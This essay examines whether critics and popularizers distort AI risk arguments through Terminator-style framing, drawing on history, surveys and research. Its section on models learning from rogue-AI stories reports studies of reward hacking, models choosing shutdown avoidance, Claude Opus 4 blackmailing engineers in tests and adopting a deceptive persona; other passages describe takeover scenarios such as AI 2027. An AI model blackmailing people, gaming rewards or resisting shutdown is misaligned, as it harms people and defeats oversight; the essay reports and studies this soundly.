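Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) came much closer to the modern argument. He complained that many people dismissed the danger because they assumed a machine can produce only what people put into it. Checkers programs had already disproved this by learning to beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. Wiener then described how a machine could do what its owners asked and still ruin them. A machine trained on a war game might win on points and sacrifice the country's survival if the rules for winning differed from what the country really wanted. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner by making unsalable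 bottles. If a machine worked faster than people could follow, they might not know when to turn it off until it was too late.

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good published "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and would set off an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. *The Terminator* came out in 1984, 24 years after Wiener's article and 19 years after Good's. Vernor Vinge's 1993 paper on the "technological singularity" and Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* came after the film, but both draw on Good.

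Fiction was still part of this history. Butler's letter became a chapter of his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, according to Osborne's *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*, and Turing referred to the novel in his talk. Wiener explained literal-minded machines with the sorcerer's apprentice and "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Good remarked that people seldom made his point about control outside science fiction, and he thought science fiction was sometimes worth taking seriously. He later advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the computer HAL kills astronauts. Vinge was a science fiction novelist as well as a mathematician. Bostrom's book opens with a fable about sparrows who want to raise an owl.

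A critic who says that films created the idea has the dates wrong, since Good published his argument before he worked on Kubrick's film. It would be fairer to say that fiction and argument influenced each other as they developed. But the dates don't explain why any particular person believes the argument today, and many people who now work on AI probably saw *The Terminator* long before they read Wiener.

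### When the origin of a belief matters

Even if everyone who worries about AI got the idea from *The Terminator*, they could still be right. A patient might learn from a soap opera that a lasting cough can be a sign of cancer, and a doctor would be foolish to ignore the cough because of where the patient heard about it. Rejecting a claim because of its origin, without considering the reasons for it, is called the genetic fallacy. A critic still has to show that one of the argument's five steps is false or unlikely.

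Lowry does try to address the argument itself in his column for The Patriot Post. He asks how a rogue AI would act in the physical world and suggests that people could unplug or contain it. But he also treats the film as a reason to feel safe, writing that people who have seen how it ends are unlikely to be foolish enough to give AI control of nuclear weapons. Coxon had warned of systems that could "hack anything" and acquire power and resources, and such a system might not need anyone to give it weapons. On this point Lowry refutes the film instead of Coxon, which makes his reply a straw man. He does mention AI-enabled attacks on nuclear systems later, but in a separate discussion of malicious people.

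The origin of a belief is relevant when it could have distorted the believer's judgment. People tend to judge how likely an event is by how easily they can think of examples, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. Drezner, in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, argues that experts and ordinary citizens both draw on fiction in this way, because history has so few examples of world-ending events. A vivid film could therefore raise someone's estimate of the danger without giving them any new evidence.

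Small distortions could have a large effect on an estimate like Carlsmith's, which multiplies six probabilities. If each premise has a 50% chance of being true given those before it, the conclusion has about a 1.6% chance. If films raise each figure to 60%, the conclusion's probability rises to about 4.7%, roughly three times as high. A critic who could show this had happened would have good grounds for lowering the estimate, though not for setting it to zero.

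Films could also make people underestimate the risk. Someone who associates it with Arnold Schwarzenegger may find it too silly to consider, and someone who expects robots with guns may overlook a gradual loss of control. A critic therefore needs evidence of whether films make people overestimate or underestimate the risk, and by how much.

Wennerberg instead suspects that some people who predict an AI apocalypse secretly enjoy it, and may like to imagine themselves as John Connor, the hero who fights the machines. He declines to judge whether their predictions are true. He is right to separate the two questions, because a suspect motive is a reason to check an estimate but can't show that it is wrong.

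### What surveys reveal about the influence of films

Evidence on whether films shape public views of AI is thin. Several surveys show that people have seen the films or think of them when AI comes up:

- In a 2016 CBS News survey, only 19% of respondents had seen none of several AI films such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*, according to *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020).
- In another survey that *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* cites, 58% said they got information about AI from films, television and social media. That category is too broad to isolate the effect of films.
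- *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science Fiction in HCI Literature* (2018) quotes a study in which researchers asked people for their impressions of the term "AI". Most of them described watching science fiction films.

These surveys don't show that the films changed anyone's mind. People who already worry about technology may choose to watch such films, and nearly everyone has seen at least one, so there are few non-viewers to compare with viewers. Cave and colleagues came a little closer by presenting eight common narratives about AI to people in the United Kingdom. Most of the narratives produced more concern than excitement. But a reaction during a survey may not last, and it doesn't measure how dangerous AI is.

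One international comparison doesn't fit the idea that Hollywood made people afraid of robots. *My Boss the Computer* (2021) asserts that fiction has greatly influenced public views of AI, but cites a 2007 study by Bartneck and colleagues as contrary evidence. Among nearly 500 participants, Americans were the most positive about robots, while Japanese and Mexican participants were more negative. This is weak evidence too, because the countries differ in many other ways and people around the world watch American films.

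An experiment could measure how much a film changes people's concern about AI. Researchers could randomly assign people to watch either *The Terminator* or an unrelated film, and ask them before, immediately afterwards and some months later how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. The surveys above don't measure this effect, so they can't show whether films explain most of the public's concern or hardly any of it.

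### Is AI risk like *The Terminator*?

Proponents of the AI risk argument often reject the comparison with films. On a podcast in 2021, the journalist Kelsey Piper said that AI risk did not look much like *The Terminator*, and that films in which robots develop a "deep loathing for humanity" had damaged work on the subject. In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, skluug argues that this denial is misleading. In skluug's view, rogue AI is both a plausible story and a real concern because AI may become more powerful than people and may not share their goals.

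skluug points out that Skynet doesn't hate anyone. A character in the first film explains that it "saw all people as a threat", and in the sequel it fights back after its operators panic and try to pull the plug. HAL turns on the crew of its spacecraft because they discuss shutting it down, which it believes would put the mission at risk. These are fictional examples of instrumental convergence, the fourth step of the AI risk argument. When proponents say that the film is about hateful robots, they attack a straw man of the film.

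In the essay, skluug accepts that some differences are real. Nobody expects time travel. The war in the film is fairly even, whereas a superintelligence might win easily, so the real danger could be "worse than Terminator". Some proponents also expect people to lose control in ways other than a sudden attack by a single system. But skluug thinks that many proponents reject the comparison mainly because they fear sounding silly. That would be dishonest, and it might not work, because listeners who are told that the danger is nothing like the film may then hear a description that sounds exactly like it.

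Films can also help a cause. skluug quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who says that *Deep Impact*, *Armageddon* and a real comet's collision with Jupiter helped win political support for work on asteroids. Ord was not optimistic about repeating this success with other risks.

The essay is right about Skynet's motive, and a proponent who denies any resemblance misdescribes the film or the argument. But simply agreeing that the two are alike would also mislead people, because the film offers little explanation of how a system could acquire goals its developers did not intend, which is one of the most disputed parts of the argument. The comparison also invites replies about details that the argument doesn't need, such as Lowry's point about giving AI nuclear weapons. Lowry suggests that people could unplug a real AI, then recalls that Skynet turned on people only after they tried to deactivate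 it. That scene illustrates why proponents doubt that unplugging an AI would be so easy, though it isn't evidence that unplugging would fail.

### Models that learn from stories about rogue AI

Language models learn from text that includes science fiction, safety research and news about AI. Some researchers worry that this text teaches models how an AI is supposed to behave. Alexander Turner, who also worked on the power-seeking theorems, set out this hypothesis in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* (2025), where he warned of the irony of "creating evil AI because some folks worried that AI would be evil".

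A model can act on a description of a behavior without seeing examples of it. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes a model that researchers fine-tuned on statements such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When they prompted the model with the information that it was Latent's AI, it responded in German.

*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, early 2025) tested whether descriptions of cheating could teach a model to cheat. The researchers wrote documents claiming that Claude often engaged in reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, but included no examples of it. After training on these documents, one large model's rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1%. Documents claiming that Claude never did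 this lowered the rate to 3.5%. The increase did not appear in every model. Realistic further training removed most of the worst behavior, such as tampering with tests, although some milder effects remained.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a fairly small model (6.9 billion parameters), varying only the material about AI in the text it first learned from. For one version they removed most text about AI, including stories about villains such as HAL. For two others they added artificial documents, about 1% of the training text, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well. The documents included research papers, news articles, science fiction and film plots.

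They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of which served a goal such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The table shows how often each model chose that misaligned action. The second column covers scenarios that the added documents discussed, and the third covers scenarios that those documents did not discuss.

| Training text | Scenarios in the added documents | Other scenarios |
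|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories and articles about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories and articles about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary text about AI seems to have made the model worse, since removing it lowered both rates. But the extra documents about bad AI had only a small effect, and none on the other scenarios. A model that chose at random would pick the misaligned action 50% of the time, so 51% is weak evidence of a consistent preference for misaligned actions. The good examples had a much larger effect. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of fiction, because the researchers removed and added factual writing along with it.

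Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training to make them helpful and safe. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about good AI. The model trained on more documents about bad AI now also did better than the ordinary one. The harmful effect did last in some versions where the researchers added the documents only near the end of initial training. They trained each version once and tested it only on multiple-choice questions, so the results may not hold for the much larger models that companies sell.

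After Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail engineers in tests, Anthropic concluded that the original source of the behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and ..." (Euronews, 2026). Futurism's *Blame Game* treated this as an attempt to shift the blame onto the internet. But in the fuller statement that the article quotes, Anthropic also admits that its later training had not improved the behavior.

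The research behind the statement indirectly supports this explanation. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, argue that Claude's safety training consisted mostly of conversations and did not prepare it to act on its own with software tools. They think that in an unfamiliar situation, it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected an AI in such a story would. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude, which fits this account. When the researchers trained a model on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and on stories about admirable AI, its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail.

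This doesn't prove that science fiction caused the blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues say only that Claude "most likely learned" its expectations from such stories, and they never tested a model that had not read those stories. A remedy can also work without revealing the cause. In another experiment, they nearly eliminated the bad behavior with conversations that had nothing to do with rogue AI, in which Claude advised people about ethical dilemmas.

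Safety research may be as much to blame as fiction for deceptive behavior in AI models. According to Transformer, Anthropic found that Claude 4 sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI during training, probably because its training data included published transcripts from the company's own experiments. Turner told Transformer that self-fulfilling misalignment is still "pretty hypothetical", though he thinks the mechanism is probably real.

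*We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, argues that later training shapes a model's values much more than stories do, and that Claude mostly behaves like the helpful assistant its developers trained it to be. The group expects later training to matter even more as companies reward models for solving hard problems, a practice that could itself encourage power-seeking. Hu and colleagues' results support the first point, but Tice and colleagues' results suggest that early reading can still matter after later training.

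If stories do make models behave worse, critics can fairly say that the danger comes partly from fiction. The danger would still be real, since blackmail does harm even if a model resorts to it because it has read about HAL. But the finding would weaken shutdown tests as evidence for the AI risk argument, since a model that resists shutdown may only be imitating a character.

Developers could filter stories about rogue AI out of the training text, but the experiment by Tice and colleagues suggests that adding examples of AI behaving well works better. AI Futures Project also sees this as an opportunity, since a company could give a model a million stories about AI systems that cooperate with people. It adds that if people switch on a superintelligence whose behavior depends on such details of its training text, they will already have failed.

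## Do popularizers who accept the risk distort the argument in the same ways?

People who accept the AI risk argument have compared AI to a demon and to *The Terminator*, and editors have put pictures of killer robots above sober warnings. A critic who refutes these versions may be answering something a popularizer really told the public. But a few words cut from an interview can make a reasonable popularizer sound absurd, so the context of each remark matters.

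### Musk's demon

On October 24, 2014, an audience member at an MIT symposium asked Musk whether he planned to go into AI. The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to 'summoning the demon'* transcribes his answer. Musk guessed that AI was probably the biggest existential threat and said he was increasingly inclined to want regulatory oversight. "With artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon," he said, recalling stories about a man with a pentagram and holy water who is sure he can control it. "Doesn't work out," he added, and the audience laughed, according to Salon (2014). When the questioner joked that no HAL 9000 would be going to Mars, Musk replied that HAL was a puppy dog by comparison.

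Musk compared developing AI to summoning a demon, as in stories where the man who summons it fails because he is overconfident. He predicted that people would lose control of AI but gave no reason, which is a different fault from predicting malice. He didn't describe what an AI would want, though listeners could easily come away expecting evil machines because demons are malicious.

Journalists covering Elon Musk's MIT speech added the idea that AI would be malicious. HotHardware's headline *Could It Be SATAN?!* replaced the demon in his metaphor with Satan. Digital Trends' *Elon Musk warns MIT students against ‘summoning the demon’ of AI* reported that he wanted oversight to prevent machines from "enslaving humanity". In the transcript, he wanted it so that people "don't do something very foolish". Anyone who knew the speech only from Digital Trends would wrongly think he had predicted enslavement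 in it.

Musk gave a much better explanation on StarTalk the year after he compared developing AI to summoning a demon. He described a superintelligence that harms people because its goal is to make them happy. After that, a critic who quoted only the demon comparison would have been choosing Musk's weakest version of the argument.

### Talk of what an AI "wants"

It is hard to explain goal-directed behavior without the word "want", and the word barely distorts the argument if a reason follows it. In a 2023 newspaper feature, Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence "wants us dead before we build any more superintelligences that might compete with it". The first three words alone would describe a murderous machine, but the rest of the clause gives an instrumental reason. Yudkowsky added that people might also die as a side effect, for example if the system built so many fusion plants that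 the oceans boiled.

Other popularizers explicitly rule out malice. Connor Leahy, who runs an AI safety company, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that he would not describe the danger as "the AI hates us". He compared people with chimpanzees, who don't control the planet because humans are better at getting what they want. The Next Web's 2019 coverage of Russell's coffee robot kept his point that the robot has "no hatred, no desire for power".

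A popularizer can also make an AI sound less dangerous than the source did. The researcher Paul Christiano described a future in which AI systems seek influence, which the journalist Dylan Matthews explained in Vox as influence over other people, like that of a founder who wins over investors. Christiano had meant control of resources in general, and named control of the military as a central example. skluug quotes Christiano's reply, in which he agrees that Vox made a mistake but says his word choice probably gave people the wrong idea. Matthews's headline said an AI disaster would not look like *The Terminator*, but Christiano thought this part of his scenario was more like the film.

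*AI 2027* is a harder test because it uses a story to make a forecast vivid. In the scenario, an AI has been covering the land with factories and solar panels, and it comes to find the remaining humans too much of an impediment. It releases biological weapons in major cities, kills most people within hours and sends drones after the survivors. Wennerberg quotes the description of the attack but starts mid-sentence, leaving out the opening words that explain the motive, so a reader of the quotation could take the AI for a sadist.

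The AI in *AI 2027* has an instrumental reason to kill people and no malice. Its robots scan the victims' brains for "future study or revival", which a machine that hated them would be unlikely to do. But the scenario follows one detailed path, so a reader who finds the chemical spray or the drones far-fetched may also reject the general argument, although none of its five steps mentions either.

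A popular story can also illustrate the reasoning correctly but get the facts wrong. In 2023 news outlets reported that an AI drone had turned on its operator in a US Air Force simulation because the operator was keeping it from its targets. That is the kind of instrumental reasoning proponents describe, but nobody had run the simulation. According to dot.LA, Colonel Hamilton, the officer who told the story, had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. He said that the Air Force wouldn't need to run it "to realize that this is a plausible outcome". Exposing the error removes supposed evidence for the argument but doesn't refute the reasoning.

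### Explanations after Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, and his announcement on X drew more than 100 million views, as Geudens reported in *What will actually cause AI to 'kill all humans'* (2026). He wrote that AI developers sincerely think their work could wipe out humanity before the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quotes his complaint that senior researchers soften their language for the press. *Anthropic Whistleblower Breaks Down the Path* (2026) reproduces his warning that superintelligent systems could soon "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources". That warning doesn't explain why AI would seek power, so explainers had to supply a reason themselves.

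Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), published the next day, filled part of that gap. It distinguishes between people using AI as a weapon and people losing control of it, and mentions that a system might be misaligned with human goals. It also usefully cautions that nobody can calculate the odds scientifically, that people mean different things by "doom", and that the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control.

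The article leaves out why a misaligned system would resist shutdown. One sentence would have been enough, since a system that is off can't achieve its goal. Without it, readers have to supply a motive themselves, and they will probably think first of hatred or ambition. The article makes this more likely by describing recent AI agents, which it doesn't identify, as acting "autonomously and maliciously". If Axios had that year's hacking incidents in mind, "maliciously" is the wrong word for at least the four that Anthropic investigated, because the company found recklessness and no goals beyond the exercise. Axios also imagines a rogue AI developing weapons "for nefarious actors", which mixes up the two dangers the article had just separated.

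The same article handles Geoffrey Hinton's estimate more carefully than some others have, reporting his 10% to 20% chance of doom together with his remark to CNN that anyone who gives such a figure "is really just making a wild guess". The Conversation, which publishes articles by academics, began a survey of five experts by citing the same range for human extinction within three decades, without any such caveat. A critic might fairly object that the number looks more scientific than it is. Hinton would agree, so the objection applies only to the way others repeat his estimate.

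Toby Walsh, an AI professor and a skeptic, explains the AI's motive more clearly than Axios did. In the Australian Human Rights Institute's *How would AI actually kill all humans?*, he says Bostrom's paperclip machine "doesn't hate humanity" but has a use for the atoms in people's bodies. He then objects that the scenario confuses intelligence with power. He argues that paperclip factories need planning permission, and that interest groups would go to court while environmental activists blocked the bulldozers.

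This is a legitimate objection to the argument's fifth step, since cleverness doesn't automatically overcome every obstacle. It is strongest against a machine that expands slowly and in public. It is weaker against a system that breaks into computers and hides from its operators, as Coxon and Axios describe, because such a system would not apply for permits.

Walsh also complains that "AI doomers" often refuse to explain how a superintelligence would kill people, on the grounds that nobody less intelligent could predict it. He names none of them, but Yudkowsky has argued this way, writing in the 2023 feature that it is easier to predict where people will end up than how they will get there. The argument has some merit, since a beginner can safely predict losing to a chess grandmaster without knowing the moves. But that prediction rests on the grandmaster's record, and there is no such record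 for a superintelligence. A popularizer who says only that resistance would be hopeless is asking the audience to accept the fifth step on trust.

More than three weeks after the resignation, the physicist Mano Singham wrote in *How could AI kill everyone?* (2026) that alarming stories had "inundated" the public, yet he was still asking the question in his title. One blogger's puzzlement is weak evidence about readers in general, but it suggests that an educated reader can see a great deal of coverage and still not understand how AI could kill everyone.

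Some responses distorted the warning itself. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. The computer scientist Cal Newport quoted him accurately, but his headline, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People*, presented the forecast as a threat. The headline may have been an angry way of asking why a company would build something its own staff consider so dangerous. Philip Ball went further in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* and blamed the industry for imposing the whole story.

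### *The AI Doc*

The year's most prominent popular account was the documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*. Its co-director Daniel Roher, anxious about becoming a father, interviews people who fear AI and people who expect great things from it. The film premiered at Sundance in January and reached Netflix in September.

The film includes a part of the argument that Axios left out. Mowshowitz writes in *Movie Review* that the film is not technical, but that the researcher Jeffrey Ladish explains the basics of instrumental convergence in it. Viewers therefore hear why a machine might seek power without valuing it for its own sake.

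Experts in the film summarize the third step, how a system could acquire goals nobody chose, by saying that AI is "grown, not programmed". MIRI's *The AI Doc* (2026), a set of answers to viewers' questions, explains what they meant. Engineers adjust hundreds of billions of numbers until a system's outputs look right, but they don't know what it has learned, so good behavior during training doesn't prove that its goals are good. A viewer who remembers only the slogan could reasonably ask why growing something should make it dangerous.

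Roher and Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology who appears in the film, discussed it on Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026), where Harris emphasized the "arms race" between companies and between countries. The Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) also promotes the film as a way to understand that race, along with jobs, surveillance and children. Competition explains why developers might build a system they think is dangerous, but not why the system would be dangerous, so a person who hears mostly about the race learns a related argument instead of the one for AI risk.

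Critics disliked the film for other reasons. Emily Bender, a linguist, agreed to an interview because she thought Roher wanted to make sense of the debate about AI and better inform his audience, but she thinks the film failed to do this. Muldowney and Bender's *A tale of two "AI" documentaries* (2026) calls it "hype of the doomer-booster variety". Techdirt's *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance* objects to the film's pairing of the "pioneering computer scientist" Fei-Fei Li with Yudkowsky, "an author of a Harry Potter fanfic". Yudkowsky did write one, but he also co-founded MIRI and worked on the shutdown problem years before it became a political issue, so the description misleads by selection, much as a weak man does. A fair complaint about balance would compare Li's arguments with his.

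### Pictures of the Terminator

In 2017 LeCun complained to The Verge that it used to be impossible to find an article about AI without a picture of the Terminator: "It was always Terminator, 100 percent." The A.V. Club's *Facebook's AI head wants us to stop worrying about Terminators* also reports that he thought the habit was fading. Yudkowsky, who disagrees with LeCun about almost everything else here, told Sam Harris a few months later that people on all sides were annoyed with journalists who put the picture on "every single article". Both men were surely exaggerating, and finding out how common such pictures are would require a count.

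Pictures of robots can mislead readers about what the AI risk argument claims, though a picture makes no claim and so can't be a straw man by itself. AI Myths' *AI = shiny humanoid robots* calls such images arguably the most visible of all misconceptions about AI. An AFP article, published by Prothom Alo as *Will AI really destroy humanity?*, introduces the Terminator with the remark that machines "surely need a physical form" to destroy humanity, then reports that experts have dismissed the idea of the cyborg. This corrects a mistake that the picture encouraged but doesn't address the argument, which doesn't require a cyborg because a system could act through computer networks or through people it paid or deceived.

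Skeptics use the same imagery. Franzen's VentureBeat column *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026), published after Coxon's resignation, appears under an AI-generated image of a robot staring at knives. In it, he says he worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill other people. Two years after his complaint, LeCun himself published an article with Zador titled *Don't Fear the Terminator*. Editors often choose headlines, but the text also opens with HAL and Skynet.

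Some people who accept the risk deliberately compare it to *The Terminator*. Musk told CNBC in June 2014 that "there have been movies about this, like Terminator" (The Register, 2014). The journalist Matthew Yglesias, who considers the risk serious, found it hard to write about in a way that most readers could follow. In *The case for Terminator analogies*, he defends the film as a way to introduce the subject and cites skluug's essay in support.

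Whether such simplification does harm depends on what people do with it. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, criticizes the view that anything drawing attention to AI risk must be good. The reviewer argues that even slightly different stories about an AI takeover call for different research and policies. People who expect a robot army might support a ban on armed robots, which would do nothing about a misaligned system in a data center.

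### Are critics answering a weak version of the argument?

The table sets an example from each side next to the argument itself.

| Distortion | Example from a critic | Example from a popularizer | What proponents argue |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will turn evil | Shermer (2017): an evil superintelligence would need traits such as vengeance | Musk (2014): developers are "summoning the demon" | A system can do great harm without malice if it pursues the wrong goal |
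| AI will have human-like ambition | Zador and LeCun in Scientific American (2019): AI did not evolve, so it has no impulse to dominate | Yudkowsky (2023): a superintelligence "wants us dead", though he goes on to give a reason | Power and survival are useful for very different goals |
| Shutdown is trivial, or impossible | Trump (2026): people will have "a little gear" to stop a robot | Axios (2026): a rogue AI could resist shutdown, with no reason given | A system may have a reason to avoid shutdown, and a capable enough one might succeed |
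| The concern is about films | Lowry (2026): people who know how *The Terminator* ends won't give AI nuclear weapons | Musk (2014): "there have been movies about this" | The five steps don't depend on any film |

Real people have put forward most of these views, so critics who rebut them are not attacking hollow men. Popularizers invoked *The Terminator*, and some suggested, without explaining why, that resistance would be hopeless. But a critic who treats a rebuttal of these remarks as an answer to Bostrom, Russell or Carlsmith as well is attacking a weak man.

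The evidence that popularizers distort the argument in the same ways is weakest for the claim that AI would be evil. Musk's metaphor suggests malice without asserting it, and Axios used "maliciously" to describe existing agents, not a future superintelligence. The clearest forecast that machines would enslave people was a reporter's paraphrase. A critic could fairly blame the press for that forecast, but attributing it to Musk's speech repeats the reporter's straw man.

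Poor popular versions of the argument also don't excuse critics who knew better ones. Shermer's evil superintelligence is still a straw man, even if a popular headline made a silly reference to Satan.

### Armstrong's list of myths

Proponents have misstated the views of skeptics too. In 2015 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published a list of myths about AI risk after several articles had quoted him in misleading ways. Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher who rejects much of the argument, answered it point by point. He called five of the eleven entries straw men:

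- Humanity will survive because it always has.
- Uncertainty about AI means that people are safe.
- Terminator robots will be involved.
- More intelligent machines will be more moral.
- AI has to be evil to be dangerous.

Armstrong did not attribute any of the five claims to a named person. Loosemore had never seen anyone of significance make the first, and he thought only a tiny minority had made anything like the second. On morality, he knew of writers who expected intelligence to bring a tendency toward better behavior, but few if any who thought it a guarantee, which was the claim Armstrong had answered. Unless someone can identify a skeptic who held these views, they look like hollow men, and the entry on morality at best exaggerates a real position.

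Loosemore was wrong about the last entry. Pagel and Provine had both reassured the public about evil or malevolent machines that same year, so Armstrong was correcting a mistake people had made. Loosemore's actual complaint was that a dangerous but indifferent AI would need a "trivially stupid" design that could never work. That is an objection to the argument, similar to Pinker's, and it doesn't show that Armstrong misrepresented anyone. Loosemore also dismissed the robot pictures as an "Eyeball Magnet" for journalists, which explains why editors use them but doesn't make Armstrong's correction unnecessary.

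Loosemore's best point concerned an entry he didn't call a straw man. Armstrong wrote that proponents aren't certain of doom and claim only that its probability is too high to ignore. Loosemore replied with a passage from Omohundro, who wrote that a goal-driven system "will resist being turned off" and will take resources without regard for anyone's safety. Omohundro began with the words "without special precautions", so he wasn't predicting certain doom. But he was much more confident than Armstrong's summary suggests, and a critic who had read him could fairly object to that confidence. Armstrong made the position easier to defend than the version some proponents had stated, an error Aikin and Casey call the iron man.

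Armstrong also called it a myth that people worried about AI want to stop AI research. Loosemore marked that denial as only partly true. Since the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, critics have been right to say that some proponents want to halt the research.

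## How often do these distortions occur, and does correcting them change minds?

Critics, popularizers and proponents have all misdescribed the other side, but a collection of examples can't show how often they do it, because people tend to pick out bad rebuttals to quote. A fair estimate would require taking a random sample of writing on AI risk and comparing every rebuttal with the view it answers. Nobody appears to have published such a count. The closest studies measure which arguments people use, what AI researchers believe and which dangers the press covers.

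### Arguments on a podcast

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) comes closest to counting these distortions. The study analyzed what guests on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, a long-form interview show, said about AI risk. Its latest version covers 493 episodes, from April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models separately broke down each guest's statements into conclusions and the premises behind them, and a third model merged the results. Two people reviewed 200 of these chains of reasoning, and neither had reservations about 196 of them.

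The guests drew 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. Ten of the optimistic chains of reasoning relied on the claim that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. Six relied on the claim that AI lacks dangerous drives because people design it, which Zador and LeCun argued in *Scientific American*. Most conclusions had only one chain, so these six represent about 7% of the optimistic conclusions.

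Even those six may not be straw men, because a guest can argue that designed systems lack dangerous drives without suggesting that anyone expects them to crave power. Koçak and colleagues didn't judge whether the premises were true or whether guests described their opponents fairly.

Another of their results is indirect evidence against the idea that critics mostly attack positions nobody holds. They paired optimistic and pessimistic conclusions from different speakers and asked whether one person could consistently hold both. For existential risk, 82% of the pairs conflicted, compared with 37% for AI's effect on jobs and 26% for its effect on human relationships. If the optimists had mainly been refuting straw men, more of the pairs should have been compatible. For example, a person can believe both that robots will never hate anyone and that a misaligned system might kill everyone. About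 two-thirds of the underlying disagreements were over causes and forecasts, and only about 4% were over definitions.

These guests had hours to explain themselves to an interviewer who knows the subject, so they probably misrepresented their opponents less than a newspaper columnist would. The method also treated each guest's reasoning as coherent, and the models supplied at least one unstated premise for 76% of all the conclusions in the study, so a careless remark could come out as a respectable argument, or iron man.

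### Lists of objections

Proponents have compiled long lists of skeptical arguments. Yampolskiy's 2021 survey names 35 objections in six groups, including technical objections, ethical objections and objections about priorities. Only two closely match the distortions discussed so far, the claims that people can always turn an AI off and that a drive for self-preservation or control has to be programmed in. A few others come close, including the claim that an AI must be conscious to be dangerous. The survey also mentions the fear of sounding like a *Terminator* fan, but as a bias among AI researchers rather than an argument.

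Yampolskiy also describes skeptics who know some of the literature but have seen only the weaker arguments for AI risk. As an example of a straw man objection, he quotes the remark that it is ludicrous to think AI systems would "wake up and take over the world". But he doesn't estimate how many skeptics fit this description or how often they use any of the 35 objections.

He is sometimes unfair to the skeptics too. He calls some of their other arguments too weak to describe and says that their names, such as "Einstein's Cat" and "Slavic Pessimism", hint at their quality, but readers can't judge an argument from a joking name.

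In 2023 Vemir Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy published a longer survey that sorts objections by the type of mistaken thinking they see in each, under headings such as "'Something' Is Impossible Illusion". Readers therefore see every objection labeled as an error before they read it. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote Shermer's point that doomsday requires a long chain of events, and call it incorrect because AI is already harmful and will become more so. This reply is a straw man because it answers a claim Shermer didn't make. He was talking about an apocalypse, and harm from today's systems doesn't show that every event in that chain will happen.

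Swoboda and colleagues examined only the three skeptical arguments they believed to be the most popular: the distraction argument, the argument from human frailty and the checkpoints argument. Only the last, which covers shutdown, overlaps with the four distortions. They chose the three by judgment and didn't count how often critics make each argument, but if they chose well, claims about evil machines, human-like ambition and films are not among the main things critics say.

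### What AI researchers believe

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of AI researchers. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Of the 1,090 people with machine learning experience who were invited, 111 responded. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

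Field based the survey's statements on 42 interviews in which the researcher Vael Gates presented AI experts with the standard arguments for existential risk. A language model extracted the experts' objections, and Field turned the nine most common into statements that respondents could accept or reject. These included the claims that people can always turn AI off and that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own. None of the nine involved evil machines or films, which suggests that experts who have just heard the argument seldom object to it on those grounds.

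The table shows five of the nine statements. The last three columns give average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Share of all respondents who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
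| Self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

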